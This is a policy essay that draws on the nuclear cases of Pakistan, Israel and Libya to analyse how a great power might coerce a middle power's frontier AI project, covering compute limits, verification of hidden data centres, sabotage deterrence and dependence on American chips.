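The cases so far suggest that, as a rough rule, allies that depend on the United States give way to its threats and isolated adversaries resist. Pakistan, Israel and Libya do not fit this pattern. Pakistan took billions of dollars in American aid and built a bomb anyway. Israel relied on the United States for its best combat aircraft, but it kept its weapons and got Washington to stop pressing it about them. Libya had no protector and had lived under sanctions for years, yet it let American planes carry its nuclear equipment away.

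### Pakistan loses one plant and builds another

In 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. Within weeks its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. In 1973 he opened talks with a French firm about a reprocessing plant, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

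At first the dispute went much like the South Korean one. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads* recounts that in June 1977 President Carter withheld 110 A-7 attack aircraft because Pakistan would not give up the plant. In September he quietly cut off development aid. The Pakistani army had overthrown Bhutto in July, but his successor, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, was no more willing to give it up. France then proposed changing the plant so that it would produce a mix of plutonium and uranium that was useless for a bomb. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and in 1978 they backed out.

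Denial had worked again, and in October 1978 Washington offered to resume aid. But Pakistan had a second route to a bomb, through uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, had stolen centrifuge designs from an enrichment company in the Netherlands, and his agents were buying parts in Europe, many of which also had other industrial uses. American analysts had been watching for plutonium, and as late as April 1978 the CIA thought that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away".

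In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, confronted Zia with satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called the charge ridiculous and offered to let American experts see any place in Pakistan, but his foreign ministry later refused to admit them. On 6 April the United States suspended aid under the Symington amendment, a 1976 law on countries that import enrichment technology. In a memorandum released by the National Security Archive, the officials who applied the law agreed that ending aid "would not contribute to achievement of our non-proliferation objectives".

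One reason is that the United States had little to take away. American economic and development aid to Pakistan was only about $60 million in 1979, according to The News International's *A chronology of US aid suspension to Pakistan*. Washington also couldn't threaten to withdraw its protection, as it could with South Korea, because it had never promised to defend Pakistan against India. Washington had suspended military assistance to both countries during their wars of 1965 and 1971 (Kronstadt 2002, *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*). Pakistan's reasons for wanting a bomb were also easy to understand. During talks in Islamabad in March 1979, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked a White House aide, Thomas Thornton, whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan. Thornton answered, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

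Hummel thought that only a security guarantee against India might change Zia's mind. Two assistant secretaries of state proposed $290 million in military and economic aid to calm Pakistani fears. Their colleagues rejected the idea, partly because Congress would never pay a country that was obviously trying to build a bomb.

### A punishment Washington could not afford

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In September 1981 the Reagan administration negotiated a five-year,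 $3.2 billion package, and Congress waived the Symington amendment for the same period. A second package, of $4 billion over six years, followed in 1986.

Pakistan now had roughly ten times as much aid to lose as in 1979, and its air force was getting American F-16 fighters. But the United States also had more to lose by cutting Pakistan off, because Pakistan could hurt it by ending its help. In 1986 British and Australian diplomats suggested that if the aid stopped, Pakistan would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow.

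In the stopping condition, L and q therefore moved in opposite directions. Suppose that aid raises the threatened loss (L) in the first example from 12 to 30, while the great power's need for the ally cuts the chance of punishment (q) from 0.8 to 0.3. Stopping then avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 30, or 6. The project is still worth 8, so the state continues, although it is far more dependent than before.

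Pakistani leaders seem to have made much the same calculation. The CIA reported that by April 1980 they believed Washington had become "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability". In July 1982 President Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to Islamabad with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering weapons components abroad. Zia denied having a weapons programme. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar I ...".

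That December Reagan told Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel outside them. In 1984 he added that enriching uranium above 5 percent would be as serious as violating any of these limits. Pakistan went above 5 percent, and the aid continued. By 1987 American intelligence had indications of enrichment above 90 percent.

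Congress tried to make the threat more automatic. In 1985 some senators wanted to end aid unless the president could certify that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House and its allies secured a weaker law, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Reagan certified this in 1986. In July 1987 US customs officers arrested a Pakistani national, Arshed Pervez, for trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. Another law, the Solarz amendment, required the US to cut off aid over this kind of smuggling. Reagan continued the aid on national security grounds, as the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes. He certified Pakistan again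 after a court had convicted Pervez.

The certification rule was meant to make punishment more likely, but it gave the administration a reason to accept Zia's denials. According to the Wilson Center, officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its nuclear work, the president could no longer certify and the aid would stop.

In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned the White House that Zia had learned he could "lie to us with impunity", and proposed making him choose between American aid and enrichment. Adelman thought Zia might choose the aid. State Department analysts had been more pessimistic in 1981, when they wrote that Pakistan "will not give up this program". Reagan never put the choice to Zia, so we don't know who was right. Pakistan depended on American aid and ignored the threat of losing it, but it had good reason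 to disbelieve that threat. Its bomb is therefore much weaker evidence than it might seem against the idea that dependence gives a great power leverage.

In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush suspended all military aid and most economic aid to Pakistan, and 71 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered were not delivered. The punishment was now real and painful, but Pakistan had already paid for the enrichment plant and learned to run it. In the first example, V rises from 8 to 20 once success is certain and there is nothing left to spend. Pakistan kept its capability and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

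The timing also damaged the American promise. Pakistan had been enriching uranium throughout the 1980s, and the change in 1990 was that the United States needed Pakistan less. After the attacks of September 2001, it needed Pakistan again and waived the nuclear sanctions. Epstein and Kronstadt (2012), in *Pakistan*, write that such swings in aid led many Pakistanis to see the United States as an ally that was not fully reliable. If punishment depends more on the protector's needs than on the ally's behaviour, q and r move closer together, and the ally has less reason to comply.

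### Israel's silence

Israel had reached a quieter accommodation with the United States ten years before the invasion of Afghanistan. It had a bomb by 1967, according to JTA's summary of an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and American intelligence found out within two years. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered studies on what to do. The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, favoured pressure. He warned that failing to check the programme would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel", according to papers at the National Security Archive.

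American officials could withhold the F-4 Phantom jets that Israel was waiting for. France, previously Israel's main supplier, had stopped selling it combat aircraft in 1967. Israel had also promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but White House documents from 1969 record that Israel took this to allow weapons that it did not test, deploy or make public. When American officials pressed Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, about the pledge and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he gave no answers and left the matter to the two countries' leaders.

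Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 26 September 1969. No written record of their conversation is available, but the National Security Archive says later documents suggest that Meir promised "no test, no declaration, no visibility". The United States in turn stopped pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Geronik (2018), this unwritten understanding is the origin of Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying anything about its nuclear status.

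Kissinger's advice is the best clue to why Nixon settled for so little. In an October memorandum quoted in Israel365 News' *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions*, he wrote that the United States had to settle for a commitment that would "prevent Israeli nuclear weapons from becoming a known factor". A secret arsenal did less harm than an acknowledged one, which would have put pressure on Arab governments to respond and on the Soviet Union to help them. Israel could also agree to secrecy without giving up anything it had built.

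Enforcing a broader demand by withholding the Phantoms would have weakened a friendly country whose neighbours had Soviet weapons and angered Israel's supporters in Congress. No American law yet required a penalty. It is hard to say which of these mattered most to Nixon, since so few people saw the information he received. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen, 2006) describes an envelope that the CIA director sent to the Oval Office that September, marked for the president alone. It probably held the latest intelligence on Israel's programme, but only the envelope survives in the file.

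The exception for Israel made later American threats harder to believe. In June 1979 Carter's special envoy on proliferation, Gerard Smith, advised against acquiescing in Pakistan's programme because the United States could already be accused of acquiescing in Israel's. He wrote that a second exception would leave the policy with little consistency. Israel's example had already given Park's staff in Seoul hope.

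### Settling for no tests and no publicity

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, dispute the common view that Washington simply gave up in such cases. They find that the United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from acquiring nuclear weapons. When that failed, it settled for deals to prevent nuclear tests, public declarations or the transfer of nuclear materials to others. Rabinowitz (2014), in *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, had already challenged the idea that the understanding with Israel was unique.

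A government can accept such a deal more easily than disarmament because it gives up much less. Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, reportedly told American officials in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in having it, not in using it. On that view, Pakistan lost very little by forgoing a test. The threat was also more believable because a nuclear test is hard to hide and Congress had made one grounds for ending aid, so the administration could not have ignored a test as it had ignored enrichment.

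Pakistan ignored the 5 percent ceiling but did not test for the rest of the 1980s, which fits this reasoning. But India did not test in those years either. When it did in May 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks, even though new American sanctions were certain. Indian restraint may therefore have done as much as American pressure to keep Pakistan from testing.

In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, thinks Rabinowitz and Miller make American policy look too consistent. In his view, the Cold War "clearly trumped" nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted. Julia Macdonald suspects that Washington would have gone further if the three countries had been less valuable to it. Both criticisms seem right about American priorities, but the fallback policy could still have achieved something. Hal Brands, another reviewer, suggests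 that it may have helped keep nuclear weapons from openly entering Middle Eastern politics.

The ban on transfers failed badly. Khan's network later supplied nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Washington had tolerated Pakistan's programme for the sake of the Afghan war, and that programme then helped three governments Washington was trying to stop. How much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales is disputed.

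An ally's dependence, then, gives its protector leverage only if the protector wants nuclear restraint more than whatever else the ally provides. This also helps explain the cases that fit the rule. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea could offer the United States anything as useful as Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. The United States pressed Taiwan hardest in the late 1970s, when it was moving towards recognising Beijing and needed Taiwan less. It pressed South Korea in 1975, after Saigon had fallen and it no longer needed Korean soldiers in Vietnam.

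### Why Libya gave in

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled since 1969. No great power protected him, and American aircraft had bombed his compound in 1986. Within weeks the United States had flown out centrifuge parts and documents, including a bomb design that Libya had bought from Khan's network.

Sanctions are one explanation for Libya's decision to give up its nuclear program. The United States banned nearly all trade with Libya in 1986. The United Nations added bans on flights and arms sales in 1992, after investigators linked Libyan agents to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. These measures left Libya short of foreign investment and oil equipment, although it could still sell oil to Europe. But the Security Council suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over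 two suspects for trial, and lifted them in September 2003. By December, Libya was bargaining mainly over the American sanctions.

Reardon is right that Libya did not disarm when the pressure was heaviest, although relief from sanctions was part of its reward for disarming. Gaddafi had learned from handing over the suspects that a concession could bring relief, which lowered r before the nuclear bargaining began.

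American officials at the time preferred to explain Libya's decision to disarm by the invasion of Iraq. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence about weapons in March 2003, just before the invasion, and the timing supports that explanation. But in secret talks with American officials in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade, Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons. It was buying centrifuges from Khan during the same period, so the offer does not prove that Gaddafi was ready to give up everything. The war probably made him more willing to include the nuclear programme, or at least to act sooner.

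In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. The secret talks had begun seven months earlier, so the seizure could not have caused them. But it made it pointless for Libya to deny its nuclear program, and American and British experts visited Libyan weapons sites within weeks. Gaddafi also learned that his supplier was compromised and that further shipments might never arrive.

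That mattered because Libya could not build the machines itself. It had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had enriched no uranium, and much of its equipment was still in boxes. If the chance of success in the first example is only 0.1, the project's value is 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0, and even a modest threat or reward would be enough to make giving it up the better choice. Gaddafi got a good deal by giving up a program that had little chance of success but that other governments feared might succeed. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

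Libya is therefore a poor guide to what an adversary would accept for a programme that worked. It does show that an isolated ruler can still agree to a deal. The secret talks let Gaddafi find out what he would receive before he conceded anything in public, and the American and British governments made clear that they wanted to change his policy, not remove him. An adversary has something to gain from a bargain if it expects to survive and to trade afterwards, but North Korea's rulers have seldom had good reason to expect both.

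### After Gaddafi's fall

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft, with American support, bombed his army for seven months. Rebels captured and killed him on 20 October.

The governments that had bargained with Gaddafi could fairly say that they had not punished him for disarming. They had never promised to help him survive an uprising, and they intervened because of what he was doing to Libyans. Keeping the programme might not have saved him either, since Libya might still have had no bomb in 2011. But a ruler considering a similar offer would notice that Gaddafi surrendered his weapons programme to countries that later helped overthrow him.

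Other leaders drew that conclusion almost at once. North Korea has cited Libya ever since. In March 2011 Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. In 2017 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said publicly that the unfortunate lesson of Libya was never to give up nuclear weapons, and to get them if you had none.

Bargains were still possible after Gaddafi's death. Iran signed the 2015 agreement only four years later, with Khamenei's consent. But Iran kept its enrichment industry and could expand it again if the other side broke its word, whereas Libya had surrendered nearly everything at the start. Iran had insisted on enrichment long before 2011, and Gaddafi's fall can only have strengthened that demand.

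The precedent also exposed a problem that a better sanctions deal would not solve. Although a great power can promise not to attack a government over its weapons, it can hardly promise to stand aside if that government starts killing its own citizens.

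## What an AI project could be forbidden to do, and whether a breach would be seen

In 1975 the United States could make the simple demand that South Korea cancel its contract for a reprocessing plant. A country can run power reactors without reprocessing, so the demand did not affect the rest of South Korea's nuclear industry. A great power that wanted to stop a frontier AI project would also have to name an act to forbid, but it is much harder to find one that covers the dangerous work and leaves ordinary AI work alone.

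### Four possible prohibitions

A limit on training compute comes closest to "no reprocessing", because it is numerical and depends on physical equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with three other drafts, which set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27.

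A limit of 10^24 operations would rule out almost any serious training on Japan's planned Noetra cluster, while a limit of 10^27 would hardly restrict it. If each chip sustained 10^15 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, the cluster would pass the lower limit in about ten hours and the higher one in about fourteen months. The lower limit would also forbid a country from repeating work whose results are already public. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

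Compute measures the effort that goes into a model, not what it can do. A limit on capability would address the danger directly, for example by forbidding any model that could design a pathogen as well as an expert. But as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop a dangerous ability. A developer might discover a breach only by testing the finished model, and by then somebody could have copied it. A government could also keep its best model away from the testers. Nuclear inspectors can act earlier because they monitor the material needed to build a bomb.

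A third possibility is to forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this could speed up progress enough to give one state lasting dominance. But developers already use coding agents routinely, so the rule would have to set a limit on automation.

Restrictions on AI research would also be very hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen of these chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and Scher considers a cluster of eight effectively undetectable. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing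 power, which would make some of the research visible.

Scher lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including whistleblowers, interviews and automated reviews of code. Many of them need the state's cooperation or a source inside the project. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can now advance frontier AI, so investigators would know whom to watch. They would lose that advantage if AI systems took over the research, since anyone who has such a system can copy it.

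The easiest breach to see would be the public release of a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing models as capable as expert virologists. A threat would have to prevent the release, because nobody can undo it. The ban would not stop a government from training a powerful model and keeping it secret. A great power that feared being overtaken could not accept that gap, though one that mainly feared terrorists might.

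### Who would see a breach

No inspectorate has a treaty right to enter AI data centres, so a great power would have to rely on satellites, sales records and spies. Large sites are fairly easy to find. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the outward signs fade as a site gets smaller. The counts in the table's last column are rough and based on estimates from 2023.

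| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

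A program for recognising data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Chip sales offer another way to look for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these, which is very unlikely, the chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 each. The IAEA, by comparison, tries to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of declared material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' records of other specialised parts could help reveal a hidden data centre.

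Hiding a large site is possible but difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling would be manageable on the seabed, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. Teague and colleagues think an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, is a more likely way to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the largest difficult to conceal.

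Most middle powers are open about their AI projects. Japan has announced how many chips Noetra will use, and governments generally advertise their AI plans to attract investment. It is harder to tell what the chips are used for, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. An enrichment plant is ambiguous too, but an inspector can take a sample and measure how far the uranium has been enriched.

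The closest equivalent in the draft treaty is continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors could also install cameras or rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. But a country that allowed all this would already have accepted most of what the great power wanted. If a country refused, the great power would probably need an informant, as the United States did in Taiwan.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

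Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^24 a little over four years from now.

Suppose each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A site with 10,000 of them, which satellites would probably find, would take nine or ten months to carry out 10^26 operations. A site with 1,000, which satellites might miss, would take about a month to carry out 10^24. So in four years, a country could take a month to train a model that is forbidden today, using a building that looks like a small hospital. A limit that stayed at 10^26 would permit this, but if negotiators lowered it to 10^24 to keep such models forbidden, outsiders would have trouble enforcing it.

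Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Their treaty would restrict research partly to prevent such jumps, but small-scale research is the activity outsiders are least likely to see. By contrast, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed fairly little since 1945.

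How hard monitoring is depends on what the great power fears. If it fears a particular ability, such as designing pathogens, monitoring gets harder every year because models with that ability become cheaper to build. If it fears being overtaken, it mainly has to watch for the best models in the world, and training those may continue to require very large sites.

A country can also save computation by copying. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent. Stealing a model's weights would save even more. In 2025 *Against racing to AGI* judged that AI companies could not keep out a determined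 state and were unlikely to manage it soon. Pakistan stole centrifuge designs but still needed years to build the machines, whereas a government that stole weights would have a finished model and need only chips to run it. It would not have broken any limit on training, because it would have trained nothing.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a kind of deterrence that needs no agreed limit. In their account, a state can expect rivals to disable its AI project if any of them thinks the project poses an unacceptable risk. They argue that no superpower would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) or let it risk losing control of such a system. A worried rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training, launch open cyberattacks on the site's power or cooling,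 and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

Data centres are hard to protect against all of this, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect each side to foresee the sabotage and hold back. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. They also recommend that states allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs everyday services.

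In the stopping condition, a threat of sabotage works mainly as denial, by lowering s, the chance that the project succeeds. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first example, the project would be worth nothing. The threat requires less assurance than most threats, because a state that has no project has nothing to sabotage. This advantage disappears if the attack would also hit data centres that hospitals and banks rely on, or if the rival threatens targets unrelated to AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues list as a possible escalation.

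They have superpowers in mind, but their reasoning would apply to any country that came close to superintelligence. The arrangement might not be very mutual for a middle power, which could lose its own project without being able to stop the American or Chinese ones. An American threat to bomb a data centre in Japan or South Korea would also be hard to believe. Secret sabotage of an ally is easier to imagine, but it deters only if the ally expects it.

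The separate non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and "small pariah states". It proposes tracking chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into models. South Korea is neither a superpower nor a pariah, but the chip controls would still affect it. Sellers would need licences that name each buyer, officials would check that the chips were where the buyer said, and chips could shut themselves down if someone moved them without permission. These conditions on buying chips would not forbid a friendly country from training a model, but a great power could later use them to enforce a ban.

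*Against racing to AGI* replies that sabotage could delay AI but probably not halt it, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. Developers may also learn to defend themselves better, perhaps by using AI to find and fix flaws in their software. If hacking stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. The paper does not reject deterrence, since a race to build AI could also lead to war. A great power would run less risk of nuclear escalation against a middle power than against another great power, unless the middle power had a nuclear protector.

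### Other ways the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections to the comparison are that AI is software, that it changes very quickly, that private companies lead its development and that compliance is hard to verify. Governments also lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful without a close match, because it supplies concepts, shows which policies are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but it does not show that a threat that worked on Seoul would work on a country building AI.

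One obstacle is that no treaty commits countries to renounce frontier AI. South Korea had just ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American officials could appeal to the treaty's purpose even though it did not forbid the plant. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their AI treaty. Until they adopt one, a country that trains a frontier model breaks no promise, and other states have less reason to join in punishing it. A demand to stop would also look more like what Reardon calls extortion.

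The United States is building the technology it would be telling others to give up. It did the same with nuclear weapons, but an American ally that gave up its bomb did not fall further behind its protector in any important way. With AI, the gap could keep growing, and *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. A government that stopped would have to trust a promise from a country that might be far more powerful by the time it had to keep it. Hatz mentions an early version of this problem. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

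A country would probably also lose more by stopping, because a frontier model is itself a civilian product with uses in almost every industry. V is therefore higher, and more companies and ministries have reason to defend the project. A country can reduce the loss by renting a foreign model or downloading an open-weight one, if it trusts that it will keep access.

Private developers can make threats harder or easier to use. A government may lack the legal power to stop a company, and a company can train its model on rented chips in another country, which leaves it unclear whom to threaten. But a company is also a smaller target, and a great power might rather sanction one company than punish a whole allied country. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (July 2026) described American threats to sanction Chinese AI developers for alleged theft of intellectual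 property and breaches of export controls.

There may also be much less time to negotiate. American officials could spend more than a year on the South Korean plant because they thought a bomb might be ten years away. By comparison, Meta's training run took at least 54 days, and Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A few rounds of warnings and refusals could outlast a training run, leaving the country with a finished model, much as Pakistan had a working enrichment plant by 1990. Buying the chips and building the data centre takes longer, so the great power would do better to make its threat during that stage, although the project may still look like any other data centre then.

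### Has anyone made such a threat?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have threatened a third country for training a frontier model. The closest case is a letter that the US State Department had drafted by August 2026 for 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. It warned that they could not belong to both the American-led AI coalition, Pax Silica, and a rival organisation that China had launched in July, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan had joined both. The draft was undated, and The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) notes that Washington might change it or never send it. The letter threatened to exclude countries for also joining China's organisation, regardless of what models they trained.

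In November 2026, *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centres abroad. Such a ban would be denial, since it would withhold data centres without asking other governments to stop anything. The Chinese warnings of "countermeasures" that Martindale mentions were about American attempts to constrain Chinese models.

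A private threat could exist without outsiders knowing, just as the American cables about Seoul stayed secret for decades. A simpler explanation for the lack of known threats is that no third country has come close enough to the frontier to provoke one. A government considering such a project today therefore has no precedent for estimating q, the chance of punishment if it goes ahead. South Korea and Taiwan were in a similar position when they began their weapons programmes.

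## What middle powers depend on for frontier AI, and what others need from them

A country trying to build a frontier model today would have to buy much of what it needed from American companies, and the US government could block many of those sales. The country would have some leverage, because those companies rely on machines, memory chips and materials from Europe and East Asia.

### The bill for an allied project

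Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates in *The Moonshot* (June 2026) that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier AI developer for about $500 billion over four years. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. He also thinks the project probably won't happen. The table lists his figures and, for each item, the outsiders best placed to withhold it.

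| Item | Rough cost ($ billion) | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 | The US government, through export licences |
| Rented computing power until those are ready | 25 | Cloud companies and the US government |
| Staff | 65 | American AI companies, in part |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 | American AI companies and the US government |
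| Buying existing AI companies | 25 | Mostly nobody outside the coalition |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 | Nobody outside the coalition |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 | Nobody outside the coalition |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, though some look like rough estimates. Leicht allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but at those rates they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. The $40 billion for some 3,000 other staff works out to more than $3 million per person a year. But halving the whole staff bill would cut the total by only about 6 percent, because more than half of the money goes on chips and the buildings for them. Delay matters more, since Leicht told Reed (2026) that he expected every six months of waiting to add about $100 billion.

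Chips are also the input that the United States controls most firmly. One American company, Nvidia, sells the chips Leicht has in mind, the government can already legally stop exports, and American buyers would buy any chips that foreigners couldn't.

Japan's Noetra cluster relies on the same supplier. Its planned data centre has a capacity of 140 megawatts, according to NVIDIA (2026), while Leicht's project would need 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts, roughly forty times as much. Construction of the Noetra data centre is due to start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Until then, Noetra will use computers run by providers in Japan.

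Noetra's money and most of its engineers are Japanese. IDC (2026) puts the government programme behind it at one trillion yen, with 387.3 billion in the first year. Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley price of $55,000 per Rubin chip, or about $1.5 billion for the 27,500 Noetra plans to use. Japan can evidently afford the chips, but it still needs American permission to receive them.

A country can lose cloud services faster than any other input, because the provider only has to close an account. The European Union gets 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to official figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Renting computing power is also expensive. Anthropic, a leading American developer, pays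 $1.25 billion a month for a single cluster, so Leicht's $25 billion would cover a similar one for twenty months.

AI coding agents are the cheapest item on the list, at well under 1 percent of the total, but losing them could slow everything else. Leicht expects agents to do most of the work at a frontier developer by 2027. He told Reed that American researchers who moved to a European laboratory would be "a lot slower" without them. Washington might not need to restrict access itself, because Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. The project would depend on these agents most at the start, when it is already behind, and should depend on them less once it has good agents of its own.

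Governments have less control over researchers, who can resign and move. Leicht wants middle powers to hire former employees of the American laboratories because they would bring unpublished techniques, and he calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects such hiring to become less useful as the laboratories share less internally and leave more of the work to AI.

Middle powers might choose not to fund a frontier AI project, even though the United States cannot withhold the money. Private investors outside the United States could not finance a project of this size, so governments would have to pay most of the cost, with no clear customers for the result. Brookings thinks even a narrower effort in industrial AI would take several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. In the EU, changes to the common budget need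 every member's agreement.

This dependence enters the stopping condition mostly through s, the chance that the project succeeds. Losing chips or agents lowers that chance without doing much harm to the rest of the economy.

### How Washington has used its control of chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of AI chips to most countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and exempted close allies from most restrictions (Freifeld 2026, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*). The administration wanted to keep advanced chips from China and preserve the American lead. A cap on chips also limits the models that a country can train, so this rule came closer than any later American measure to restraining foreign AI projects in general. But it only withheld supplies and did not require any government to stop a project.

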